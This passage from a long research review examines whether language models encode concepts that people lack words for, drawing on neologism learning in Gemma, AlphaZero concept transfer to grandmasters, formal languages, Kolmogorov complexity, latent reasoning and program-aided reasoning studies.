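A model may even be able to define a new word trained for such a concept. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained words for seven concepts in Gemma 3 4B and then asked the model to define them. The words were trained only on responses that showed each concept, without descriptions, yet the model's definitions were often usable. For example, it defined the word for wrong answers as a complete lack of understanding of the prompt.

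To test a definition, the researchers put it into the prompt in place of the word and measured how far it moved the model's behaviour:

$$\frac{\text{score with the definition} - \text{ordinary score}}{\text{score of the training examples} - \text{ordinary score}}.$$

Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples for "single sentence" averaged 1.2. A definition that brings the average down to 15.8 therefore closes 65% of the gap. A result above 100% means the effect was stronger than in the training examples.

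| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short text | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

To produce the long descriptions, Gemma answered a twelve-item questionnaire, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the answers into one instruction. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that for "like", Gemini based its instruction on how often the word appeared in the answers rather than on what they claimed. Gemini could have identified flattery in a similar way, since flattering answers reveal the concept whatever they say.

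The synonyms have a different weakness, in that some seem to be left over from the start of training. Training for the "like" word started from the embedding of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for the trained word included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated". These had almost no effect on how often the model wrote "like".

In an early trial, Gemma's output wrongly described the word for single-sentence answers as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and gave "lack" as a synonym. "Lack" looked wrong, but the prompt "Give me a lack answer" reduced Gemma's average from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 37 to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. They are a reason not to take a model's vocabulary at face value, but this one doesn't involve a new concept. For these two models, both from Google, "lack" can mean "brief", which is a concept people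 already have.

People had also chosen all seven concepts in the table. Another word came closer to a machine's own concept. It stood for responses that Gemini would give a higher probability than it gives a reference response, which readers would struggle to judge. Gemma produced such responses to 67% of questions when the prompt contained the trained word, and to 28% when it contained five examples instead. So a new word can pass a pattern from one model to another even if people can't recognize the pattern, though in this case they can still define it.

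### Chess concepts taught by example

To find a concept that people lack, researchers need a system that knows something people don't. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, is far stronger than any human player and learned entirely by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores how the game could continue. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in the network without first deciding what the concepts should be about.

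They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Such positions probably call for something the program learned late. In each, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with inferior lines it had considered, leaving out lines it rated about equally. They then looked for a direction $v$ in the activations that the chosen line has more of at every step:

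$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t \le T.$$

Here $z_t^+$ is the activation at step $t$ of the chosen line, and $z_t^-$ is the activation at the same step of an inferior one. Minimizing $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values in $v$, favours directions with few nonzero entries. Setting $v$ to zero satisfies the conditions as written, so a working version needs another rule to exclude that solution. If a plan is meant to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality reverses.

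An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), tested the general approach on concepts that players already have, using labelled positions. In one late layer, the inequalities held in 99% of new cases for the presence of a particular piece, 92% for strategic themes, and 76% for concepts built into Stockfish, another chess engine. Amplifying the direction for one of these concepts also shifted AlphaZero's moves towards that concept.

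Most of the directions found without labels were of no use, so the researchers applied two filters.

**Teachability.** They took a version of AlphaZero from earlier in its training, which agreed with the finished program on the best move in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrated a concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. A concept passed if this training helped the earlier version more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games did. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

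To test whether each concept was novel, the researchers recorded the network's activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and extracted the main directions of variation in each set. They then tried to rebuild each concept's direction from the first $k$ directions of each set. A concept passed only if AlphaZero's set gave the smaller error for every $k$ they tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the earlier filter, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

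The novelty filter shows only that AlphaZero's games express a concept better than human games do, not that no human has ever used it.

Four grandmasters, all of whom had held a world championship title, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each first solved about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They next saw AlphaZero's continuations for these puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or a definition for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

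| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12. But scores change by whole puzzles, and if each concept counts as one observation, any changes that fit these counts and this average have a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than they report.

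The players may also have learned something more general, such as that the best moves in these puzzles tend to look unnatural. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely with such experienced players. They controlled for general learning in the machine student by training other students on random AlphaZero positions, but they had no such control for the grandmasters. They call the study a proof of concept.

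One puzzle illustrates what the players had to learn. The grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which invited Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposes the Black king, so the apparently wasted move lets White give up the queen for a bishop and a knight several moves later and come out ahead. If the pawn had not advanced, the same sacrifice would lose.

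A person can explain that plan in English and chess notation, but would find it harder to say what the plan has in common with the other puzzles for the same concept. The researchers suggest that the concept uses tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive ends, which would fit a good deal of chess. They warn that their descriptions may not capture it fully. The grandmaster who studied this concept still went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. If that improvement is real, the grandmaster learned from examples, without a verbal definition, an idea that is at least unusual in human play. Polanyi thought people learn what a new term refers to in much the same way.

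### The claim that some concepts are out of reach

The chess study selected concepts that someone could learn. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, raise the possibility that language models use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept at all. They call the set of all distinctions that a model represents and uses $M$, and the part of it that people can adequately relate to their own concepts $H$. The remainder is

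$$X = M \setminus H,$$

and anything in it would be inexpressible knowledge. They also argue that there are more possible distinctions between internal states than finite descriptions, but, as they say, this leaves open which of those distinctions a trained model uses.

To count as a candidate for $X$, an internal structure has to meet three criteria:

1. Researchers can find it repeatedly across a defined range of contexts.
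2. Interventions on it change the model's computation or behaviour.
3. The available methods of interpretation give a weak or unstable account of its meaning, while the structure itself remains stable.

Suppose a direction in a model's activation space is active during certain proofs, musical passages and quarrels, and changing it alters what the model writes about all of them. If every attempt to label the direction produces a different label, it is a candidate for a concept that people have no word for.

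This example is imaginary, as are those Pierucci and colleagues give, and $X$ seems to have no confirmed members. Some of their cases would not qualify for long. One of them, the "echoid", makes distant positions in a text more likely to share a feature of spelling. That is a strange thing for a model to track, but people can describe it in one sentence.

The chess concepts are the closest real examples, although AlphaZero is not a language model. They recur across many positions and are hard to describe neatly. But the test of amplifying a direction used known human concepts, so the machine students provide only indirect support for the second criterion. To the extent that grandmasters can learn the chess concepts, those concepts belong in $H$, whether or not anyone names them.

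The third criterion is the hardest to establish because it depends on an interpreter's failure, which can have several causes. There may be no human concept that fits, but the direction may also mix two ordinary concepts, or nobody may have looked at enough examples. Better methods could later move a candidate from $X$ to $H$.

### Have researchers looked in the right places?

Pierucci and colleagues compare the lack of a clear case to Fermi's question about extraterrestrial life. They ask why interpretability keeps finding familiar distinctions inside models when so many kinds are possible, and answer that researchers search with human labels. A probe for refusal, for example, can only find refusal. Researchers usually judge even methods that need no labels, such as sparse autoencoders, by whether people can name what they find, and the J-space contains only what bears on existing words.

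*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) compared AlphaZero's network with human chess concepts and found many strong correspondences. Schut and colleagues searched the network without labels and found directions in it that no standard chess term describes. But they had filtered for novelty, so their result doesn't show how common such directions are.

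However, AlphaZero also learned many human concepts without ever seeing a human game, presumably because they help to win at chess. Language models have a similar incentive to learn human concepts, and a further one because their training consists largely of predicting what people write. Pierucci and colleagues accept that this should produce a large overlap with human concepts, and they add that training may also create intermediate steps with no natural human meaning. It may, but people can sometimes describe unfamiliar steps in ordinary language. For example, Claude's way of adding 36 and 59 is unlike any method taught in schools, yet a few English sentences are enough to describe it.

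If models use concepts for which people have no words, those concepts may be easier to find in systems that learn less from human text. Pierucci and colleagues give two examples of such systems, though neither is evidence about today's language models. In one, programs trained to cooperate developed their own signals, which worked almost perfectly for them but which people could hardly interpret. The other is networks that learn from electronic noses, since people have few words for smells.

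The other reply is that people can have a concept without having a single word for it. Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, and English does not, but English speakers can see the difference and describe it in two words. In their position paper, Hewitt and colleagues use the Dutch word *gezelligheid* to show how hard some ideas are to express without the right word. They then explain it in a short parenthesis as a sense of warmth, cosiness and sometimes friendship. They concede that ordinary language may be able to describe every machine concept, though perhaps only in a long and cumbersome way. They argue for new words because people think and talk better with short ones. It would be tiresome to define a house at every mention, and nobody could form "houseboat" from the definition. That is a good reason to coin words, but it would apply just as well if $X$ were empty.

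The grandmaster experiment suggests a way to tell the two situations apart without relying on descriptions. Researchers could show people many examples of a candidate concept and test whether they can recognize new ones. If they can, they lacked only the word. If they still fail after long practice, while a small network learns the distinction from the same examples, that would be better evidence that the concept belongs to $X$ than any number of failed attempts to label it. The experiment can't settle this for the five concepts on which scores did not rise, because each player's score on a concept depended on about four puzzles.

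## Could a formal language express what English cannot?

A new word adds one concept to English. In the seventeenth century, the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz planned something larger, a language that would replace ordinary words in reasoning. It would have a character for each of a small number of simple ideas and would express every other idea by combining them. It would also have a method of calculation, so that people who disagreed could work out who was right, much as they would check a sum. Leibniz hoped to use the language for mathematics, science, metaphysics and law, but he never got beyond the preliminaries.

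### What strictness is good for

The logician Gottlob Frege, in *Begriffsschrift* (1879), took up a smaller part of the plan. He wanted to find out how much of arithmetic follows from logic alone, so his proofs could not rely on intuition to fill gaps. As the relations grew more complicated, he could state them less precisely in ordinary language, even when he accepted clumsy sentences. He therefore invented a notation that records only the parts of a statement's meaning that affect what can be inferred from it. Its first purpose was to test chains of inference and to expose "every presupposition that tries to sneak in unnoticed".

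Frege compared ordinary language to the eye and his notation to a microscope. The eye works in far more situations, and the microscope is useless in most of them, but a scientist needs it when sharp resolution matters. Frege wrote that one should not mind if his work contained no new truths, because an improvement in method also advances science. He did not make the stronger claim that a formal language can reveal things ordinary language cannot, as a microscope reveals things no eye can see.

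In *What We've Built Is a Computational Language (and That's Very Important!)*, Stephen Wolfram (2019) says he believes a "computational language" can do for almost any subject what notation did for mathematics. He points out that five hundred years ago people had to write out mathematics in words, and he credits the notation that followed (+, ×, =) with making algebra and calculus feasible. His example is his own product, the Wolfram Language, which in 2019 had more than 5,600 built-in functions and millions of entities such as planets and cities.

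Wolfram's best evidence comes from writing exercises for a textbook. He knew at once what he wanted to say in the Wolfram Language, but his English versions of the harder exercises were hard to read and rather like legalese. He has spent decades designing the language, so he naturally finds it easier to use than other people do, but programmers who have tried to dictate code over the phone will recognize the problem.

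Wolfram also argues that a formal version of a request lets people see how a computer has interpreted it. If a user types "ny", Wolfram's software has to choose between New York State and New York City, and it displays its choice so the user can correct it. In a conversation entirely in English, a misunderstanding might go unnoticed for some time.

A formal claim also commits its author to predictions. Suppose someone says that the essay-marking model takes marks off writers who grew up speaking another language. Let $q$ be the mark an essay would otherwise get. Let $F$ be 1 if the model registers a foreign first language and 0 if it does not, and let $a$ be the number of missing articles ("a" or "the"). The claim could then mean either of these:

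$$\text{mark} = q - F \qquad\text{or}\qquad \text{mark} = q - \tfrac{a}{4}.$$

With $q = 7$, the two formulas agree about an essay by a non-native speaker who leaves out four articles, but they disagree about other cases:

| Case | $q - F$ | $q - a/4$ |
|---|---|---|
| The original essay | 6 | 6 |
| Someone adds the missing articles, but the model still registers a foreign first language | 6 | 7 |
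| The essay has four missing articles, but the model registers a native speaker | 7 | 6 |

The English sentence is vague enough to fit both columns, so someone who believes it could count almost any result as confirmation. The last row is the intervention from the original example, where the mark rose to seven, which supports the first formula if the intervention changed nothing else.

A program can also detect when exact statements contradict each other. The model might write on one page that the writer's first language had no effect on her mark of six, and on another that a native speaker would have got seven for the same essay. If $m(F)$ is the mark for each value of $F$, the first statement means that $m(0) = m(1) = 6$ and the second that $m(0) = 7$. A program can find that these imply 6 = 7 without any information about essays, although it can't determine which statement is false.

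These are real advantages, but English could have provided them too. "One mark off for a foreign first language" and "a quarter of a mark off for each missing article" are as exact as the formulas. A formal language makes it harder to be vague than English does.

In *Making Wolfram Tech Available as a Foundation Tool for LLM Systems* (February 2026), Wolfram extends his argument to AI and calls his language the perfect medium for AIs to "think" and "reason" computationally. The article announces products he sells and reports no experiment. The products insert results calculated by his software into the text a language model writes. This may make the text more accurate, but the added information comes from the software, so it reveals nothing about what the model had encoded.

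### More distinctions than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues, who suggested that models may use distinctions for which people have no concept, also offer a mathematical argument that descriptions must run out. It has four steps:

1. Let $\mathcal{Z}$ be the set of all possible states (activations) at one layer and one position.
2. A property divides the states into those that have it and those that don't, so every property corresponds to a subset of $\mathcal{Z}$. "The refusal direction exceeds a certain threshold" picks out one such subset.
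3. A description is a finite string of symbols from a finite or countable alphabet. One can number all such strings 1, 2, 3 and so on, so they describe at most a countable set of properties.
4. If $\mathcal{Z}$ is infinite, no numbered list can contain all its subsets.

The last step is a theorem of Georg Cantor's, and the proof is short. Suppose that a list $P_1, P_2, P_3, \ldots$ contained every property. Choose a different state for each entry, $s_1, s_2, s_3, \ldots$, and define

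$$D = \{\, s_k : s_k \notin P_k \,\}.$$

$D$ differs from $P_1$ because exactly one of them contains $s_1$, from $P_2$ because exactly one of them contains $s_2$, and so on down the list. So the list is incomplete, because it leaves out the property $D$.

It follows that some properties have no finite description. But Pierucci and colleagues count mathematics, computer code and diagrams encoded in symbols as descriptions, so the proof applies to logic and Python as well as to English. If this were why models cannot state everything they know, a formal language would have the same limit.

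It is unlikely to be the reason. Most subsets of $\mathcal{Z}$ are arbitrary, and Pierucci and colleagues say that most of them need not matter to the model. But any property that a trained network computes has a finite description. For example, one set contains the activations from which the remaining layers would make "six" the most probable next word. Those layers consist of a finite number of weights and operations, which, written out, are an exact formal test of whether an activation belongs to the set.

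A language model's files already formally describe every distinction the model uses, including any for which people have no concept. For Llama 3.1 8B, that description is eight billion numbers long, though a shorter one may exist. Researchers have had such files for years but still don't understand the models, because they lack a description short enough to follow.

Pierucci and colleagues arrive at the question of length through a different argument. Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so $\mathcal{Z}$ is finite. If it has $N$ states, there are $2^N$ properties, and a person could in principle describe any of them by listing the states that have it, though the list might be far too long to write.

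### How long a description has to be

Suppose an activation consisted of only ten yes-or-no values. It would have 1,024 possible states and $2^{1024}$ possible properties. A table with one bit for each state can describe any of these properties in 1,024 bits. There are fewer than $2^{1000}$ binary strings shorter than 1,000 bits, so fewer than one property in 16 million can have a description that short. For nearly all the properties, then, no language, however well designed, can give a description much shorter than the table.

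The interesting properties are the exceptions, which have some regularity that a short description can exploit. Here the choice of language does matter, but there is a limit to how much. Mathematicians call a programming language universal if people can write any possible computation in it. The length of the shortest program in language $A$ that produces an object $x$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $x$, or $K_A(x)$. For any two universal languages $A$ and $B$,

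$$\lvert K_A(x) - K_B(x) \rvert \le c,$$

where the constant $c$ depends on the two languages but not on $x$.

To see why, suppose that $x$ has a short program in $B$. Someone who has to use $A$ can write an interpreter, which is a program in $A$ that runs programs written in $B$, and attach the $B$ program to it. The result is a program in $A$ that produces $x$, and it is longer than the $B$ program only by the length of the interpreter. The same interpreter works for every $x$, so the extra length is always the same.

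English isn't a programming language, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it. But people learn Python from English textbooks and can then accept any Python program as a description. The textbook serves as the interpreter, so in this sense English can express whatever Python can, with the length of the textbook added to the description.

That extra length can be large. If an interpreter takes up a million bits, then under the theorem an object could need a hundred bits in one language and about a million in the other. The difference hardly matters for an object that needs a billion bits in either language. But explanations for people have to be short, so an extra million bits can make one unusable. The theorem also doesn't account for how long a program takes to run or how hard it is to read. Both Roman and modern numerals can express 188, but the Roman version, CLXXXVIII, takes nine letters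 and is harder to multiply with.

Defining a new symbol makes a text shorter overall if the symbol is used often enough. Suppose the definition takes 2,000 bits and the symbol replaces a 200-bit paraphrase with a 17-bit token. Each use saves 183 bits, so after eleven uses the symbol has saved more bits than its definition took.

The benefit depends on choosing symbols that suit the network. In his earlier essay *Computational Law, Symbolic Discourse and the AI Constitution*, Wolfram (2016) says that the concepts a society has developed determine what a language for everyday discourse captures, and that existing words usually reflect those concepts. This approach is sensible for contracts, which he had in mind, but the resulting symbols would shorten descriptions of things people already talk about and do less for a distinction that only a network makes. Wolfram also expects new concepts to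 keep appearing, so he thinks no such language can ever be complete.

### What fits into a token

Another argument that words are inadequate is that a token can hold far less information than an activation. An activation of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits, while one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most $\log_2 128{,}000 \approx 17$ bits. Copying out an arbitrary activation of that size would take at least 3,863 tokens.

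A larger vocabulary of formal symbols would not help much, because doubling the vocabulary adds only one bit to each symbol. Even in a language with a billion symbols, each symbol would carry at most 30 bits.

But an activation may carry far less information than the 65,536 bits it has room for. Suppose the model has read a prompt of 20 tokens. Its weights are fixed, so the prompt completely determines the activation at the last token. There are at most $128{,}000^{20}$ such prompts, so the activation can take at most that many values and carries at most about 340 bits of information about the prompt. For anyone who can run the model, those 20 tokens describe the activation exactly, and in far fewer than 3,863 tokens, but they don't explain it.

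Capacity also differs from knowledge in other ways. If rounding every number in an activation from 16 bits to eight changes no answers, half the space held nothing the model needed. But a single bit that records whether an essay's writer is a native speaker could lower the mark a model gives her.

### Reasoning without words

If putting their reasoning into words holds models back, they should do better when they can skip that step. The altered GPT-2 that Quanta Magazine describes gave mixed results, and it did worse than written reasoning on elementary mathematics. Shibo Hao suspects it would have done better at the mathematics if its developers had trained it to reason without tokens from the start. They also limited how many times it could feed an activation back in before it had to produce text.

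A team led by Tom Goldstein, of the University of Maryland, published a larger model in 2025, with 3.5 billion parameters. It has eight layers and can repeat the middle four, so 25 passes through those four give 104 layers of computation in total. The model doesn't turn its intermediate results into tokens between passes. It stops repeating when these results no longer change much, so it can do more computation on some questions than on others. It took about 3.5 more passes on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics.

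The looped model was about 28% accurate on elementary mathematics problems, while OLMo-7B, which has twice as many parameters, was about 4% accurate. The two models differ in training as well as design, so looping can't explain the whole difference, although OLMo-7B was trained for longer.

These results show that models can sometimes do useful work without putting it into words, but not that words could not have expressed it. Goldstein's model can perform many more operations in a row before each word, but written reasoning also gives a model more steps. Hao attributes his model's gains to keeping several possibilities open, which a logical formula can also do by joining them with "or". The formula has to spell out each possibility, though, and needs further symbols to record how likely each is, so the advantage of the numbers may be that they are more compact.

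If Hao is right, a formal language could hinder the model by making it commit itself sooner. But people may find it harder to follow a model that reasons without words. Luke Zettlemoyer, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who worked on neither project, points out that models learn their reasoning from human text and so tend to reason in human ways.

### Where the symbols get their meaning

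A formal statement can only describe things that its language can represent. In 2016 Wolfram considered the sentence "you should eat a banana". His language already had an entry for "banana" but no meaningful way to represent "you", "should" or "eat". To add "eat", he proposed choosing one standard meaning, such as the ingestion of food by a person or animal, and ignoring others, such as "this function eats its arguments". He accepts that this loses nuance, as when "Hey, will you work out 2+2 for me" becomes the same formula as "2+2". In 2023, in the Wolfram Institute's *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?*, he wrote that the language could represent "two pounds of apples" but not yet "I bought".

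The definition of "eat" is in English, so anyone who wonders whether drinking soup counts has to ask what "ingestion" and "food" mean. The formal symbol doesn't help. A program that checks proofs wouldn't detect a mistake in the definition either, because it checks only the pattern of the symbols. If someone replaced "Examiner", "Essay" and "Read" with P, Q and R throughout the earlier formulas, every valid proof would remain valid. The program can't detect that "Essay" was supposed to include laboratory reports.

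Wolfram agrees that the names of his functions rely on people's understanding of English, but he thinks their meanings do not. In his view, English words get their meaning from a "social contract" among speakers, while a formal expression has a definite effect on a computer. This is convincing for a function such as `StringLength`, which counts the characters in a piece of text, because running it settles every question about what it means. It is less convincing for "planet". A programmer can make the term exact by deciding whether it includes planets around other stars, but the definition will still misdescribe a model's concept if the model groups planets differently.

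Statements about the model itself can use symbols that have no English definition. For example, a researcher could define $Z$ as true whenever $w \cdot x + b > 0$ at layer 16, and the network's numbers would fix its meaning. Pierucci and colleagues call this designation, which means identifying an internal structure by coordinates or a procedure, whether or not anyone can say what it stands for. Relating the structure to human concepts is a further step, which they call interpretation. A formal language is good at designation, and researchers already use one whenever they write down a probe, but a reader who learns that $Z$ is true still doesn't know what $Z$ represents.

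Frege admitted that his notation, like ordinary language, would fail to reproduce ideas in a pure form, and he thought this was probably unavoidable. But he expected it to distort ideas in a completely different way, so that using it would protect people against the distortions of ordinary language. On that view, the best reason to describe a model in both English and symbols is that they are likely to mislead in different ways.

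### Skills that may have no short rule

Some skills may have no compact description. In *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, Rémy Demichelis (2024) draws partly on the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine to argue that the search for complete explanations of neural networks is futile. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean the rabbit, its ears or its posture, and the pointing doesn't settle which. Demichelis thinks a network learning from labelled pictures is in the same position. One such network identified wolves by the snow around them, because all the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow.

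A rule may not remove the ambiguity, because people also need to know how to apply it. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that if they need a second rule for that, they will need a third to apply the second. In his view, people learn what words mean by using them in particular situations, which he called language games. Demichelis adds that developers turned to neural networks for tasks such as recognizing animals because nobody could write down the rules. He therefore thinks it makes no sense to demand those rules afterwards, and that people will have to settle for partial interpretations.

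The regress is less of a problem for a computer than for a speaker. A network multiplies and adds numbers, and the machine does this without needing another rule to interpret the operations. The weights are therefore a complete set of rules for what the network does. Demichelis's example, in which researchers found that the network relied on snow, also shows that a useful explanation can be short.

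His argument is stronger as a claim about length. He quotes Marco Ribeiro and colleagues, who developed a widely used method for explaining classifiers, as saying that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model. He compares such an explanation to the map in a story by Jorge Luis Borges, which is as large as the empire it represents and therefore useless. Ribeiro and colleagues also doubt that anyone could understand a prediction when hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly to it, even if they could inspect each weight.

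Arithmetic bears them out. Suppose the essay-marking model uses 1,000 independent features, such as the length of the third sentence or the number of semicolons, and each moves the mark up or down by the same tiny amount $k$:

$$\text{mark} = q + k \sum_{i=1}^{1000} c_i, \qquad c_i = \pm 1.$$

The formula is exact, and a program could use it to check every mark. But if each feature is as likely to be $+1$ as $-1$, each one accounts for a thousandth of the variation the features cause, so an explanation that names ten of them covers 1% of it. If the features have nothing in common, a short account in English or in symbols must leave nearly everything out, even though the model might mark very well.

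A short rule for a task may also fail to describe the network that performs it. Wolfram gives the example of small networks trained to continue sequences of brackets. The rule is never to close more brackets than are open, and to close them all before the end. One of these networks, with about 400,000 weights, was trained on about ten million examples. It handled short sequences but began to fail on longer ones, and in one case it gave a probability of 15% to a closing bracket that had nothing to close. A faithful description of this network would have to include its mistakes, which the rule leaves out.

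## What do models reveal when they must answer in code, logic or proofs?

To find out whether a model states more in a formal language than in English, researchers would have to ask it the same questions in both and count the correct content that appears only in the formal answers. No published study seems to have reported such a count, though a few come close.

### What a fair comparison would need

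Let $E_1$ be the set of correct statements in the model's English answers and $F$ the set in its formal answers. The number of statements in $F$ but not in $E_1$ would be misleading by itself, because a second round of English answers would also contain things the first left out. If $E_2$ is that second round, the gain from the formal language is

$$|F \setminus E_1| - |E_2 \setminus E_1|.$$

Suppose the essay-marking model comments in English on structure and argument, and its formal answer adds a term for missing articles. If a second English comment adds a remark about spelling, the gain from the formal language is 1 − 1 = 0, because asking again in English added as much as switching languages did.

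The model also needs equal room to reason in the English and formal versions. Neither version may use a calculator or solver, or the count will include that program's work. Someone has to check the statements independently. Researchers should also ask the model in English about anything that appeared only in the formal answers. If it answers correctly, it knew the information but hadn't stated it, and a better question would have worked as well as the formal language.

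### Judging descriptions with and without a formal step

The closest test comes from computer science teaching. In *NILE*, Kneisel, Schmellenkamp and colleagues (2026) collected students' descriptions of 11 sets of strings, such as "all strings of a's and b's that contain aaa". They used GPT-OSS-120B to grade 2,040 usable descriptions as right or wrong in three ways. In the direct version, the model compared the student's description with the instructor's and gave a verdict. In the other two, it translated the student's description into a formal language, and an algorithm checked whether the translation matched the correct set. One of these used standard notations (regular expressions and grammars), and the other used NILE, a language the researchers designed to follow the structure of ordinary descriptions. The model had never seen NILE and learned it from 62 examples in the prompt.

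The direct verdicts were right 95.9% of the time, compared with 95.6% for verdicts through NILE and 93.8% for verdicts through the standard notations. Kneisel and colleagues don't report how many descriptions the model judged correctly only with the formal step, but their results by group set limits on that number. "Regular" patterns are those a machine with a fixed amount of memory can check. The "context-free" patterns in this study require counting without limit, such as checking that a string has as many b's as a's.

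| Group | Descriptions | Right directly | Right through NILE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular, used to design the prompts | 711 | 676 | 699 | +23 |
| Regular, new | 585 | 564 | 574 | +10 |
| Context-free, used to design the prompts | 348 | 343 | 347 | +4 |
| Context-free, new | 396 | 373 | 330 | −43 |
| All | 2,040 | 1,956 | 1,950 | −6 |

NILE gave 23 more right verdicts than the direct method in the first group, so it must have corrected at least 23 of the direct method's mistakes there. The next two groups raise that minimum to 37. The maximum is 84, because the direct method made only 84 mistakes. The formal step therefore corrected the verdict on between 1.8% and 4.1% of the descriptions, and it turned at least 43 right verdicts wrong.

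That is a gain on some questions, but it doesn't show that the model revealed hidden knowledge. The algorithm did the comparing, which the model had to do itself in the direct version. The model also wasn't asked for direct verdicts a second time, so we don't know how many mistakes another attempt would have corrected. And a right verdict doesn't require a right translation. If a student's description is wrong and the model mistranslates it into another wrong one, the algorithm still correctly rejects it. With the standard notations, 1,913 verdicts were right but only 1,632 translations were, so at least 281 right verdicts came from a wrong or missing translation.

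The formal version was more useful for showing what was wrong with a description. A student might write "strings with three a's" when the correct description is "strings with three consecutive a's". In NILE these become `HAS(=3, a)` and `HAS(REP(=3, a))`, so a program can find the missing `REP` and prompt the student to check whether the a's can be in any position. This works only if the translation keeps the structure of the English. NILE translations were both correct and structurally faithful 85% of the time, compared with 24% for the standard notations, which often describe the same set with a different structure. For example, "Every a is directly followed by a b" becomes the regular expression $(b + c + ab)^*$, which has no symbol for "every" or "followed by".

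### What a fixed format costs

Most of NILE's losses on the new context-free patterns probably came from grammar errors. On one pattern, the model kept putting two variables under a single quantifier. NILE doesn't allow this, but the rule wasn't in the prompt. Adding two examples to the prompt raised the share of correct verdicts across the group from 83.3% to 93.7%, close to the direct method's 94.2%. The researchers added the examples after seeing the results, so this is weaker evidence than a fresh test, but it suggests that a model can understand a description and still fail to write it in an unfamiliar notation.

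Researchers have debated whether restricting a model's output format harms its reasoning since Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) published *Let Me Speak Freely?*. They asked models to answer in formats such as JSON, which stores information under named fields, and found that reasoning got worse, generally more so under stricter formats. Performance on some classification tasks improved. But in one reasoning task, GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON answers always put the "answer" field before the "reason" field. The model therefore answered before writing any reasoning, so the test measured the loss of the chain of thought as well as the effect of JSON.

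In *Say What You Mean* (2024), Will Kurt of the company .txt repeated three of the tasks with a model from the Llama 3 family, using matching prompts and a format that left room for reasoning first. Structured answers scored one to four percentage points higher on all three. His company makes software for structured output, so it has an interest in the result. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) also found gains of up to about four points.

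*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) helps to reconcile these findings. If a grammar allows only the final answer, the model can't write out the steps that harder problems require. *CRANE* let the model reason freely and applied the grammar only to the formal parts of its output. Accuracy on symbolic mathematics and logic problems was up to 10 percentage points higher than with the comparison methods, which included applying the grammar to the whole output and not using one at all.

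So a strict format doesn't have to make a model's answers worse if the model can reason first. But much of that reasoning is then in ordinary language, with the same omissions as any other chain of thought. Higher scores also don't show that the format brought out extra knowledge, because a format can raise scores just by preventing answers that are incomplete or that the grading program can't read.

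### Answers that a program computes

Program-aided reasoning goes further and makes the formal text produce the answer. In *PAL* (2022), Gao, Madaan and colleagues had a model write a short Python program for each problem, which the computer then ran. For a teacher who has 46 essays to mark and marks seven a day for four days, the model might write:

```python
essays = 46
marked = 7 * 4
answer = essays - marked
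```

The computer returns 18. With the Codex model, this method solved 72% of a set of elementary mathematics problems, compared with about 66% for reasoning in English. When the researchers replaced numbers in the problems with much larger ones, accuracy fell to about 61% for the programs and to less than 25% for English reasoning. The problems still required the same operations, so most of the difference must come from arithmetic, which the computer did when the model wrote programs.

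*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to other subjects. The model translates a question into a mixture of English and a formal language suited to the task, such as Python for arithmetic or a planning language for a robot's movements. A solver then computes the answer from the formal part, so the formal steps are guaranteed to determine the answer, unlike the steps in an ordinary chain of thought. The method did better than ordinary chain of thought on 9 of 10 benchmarks.

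The guarantee begins only once the program exists, and the researchers acknowledge that the translation which produces it remains opaque. Suppose the essay-marking model writes this:

```python
quality = 7
organisation_penalty = 1
mark = quality - organisation_penalty
```

The mark is the result of running these lines. But if the model put a 1 in the second line because it detected a foreign first language, the reason written in the program is false, and running the program won't show that. Finding this out would still require intervening on the model's activations.

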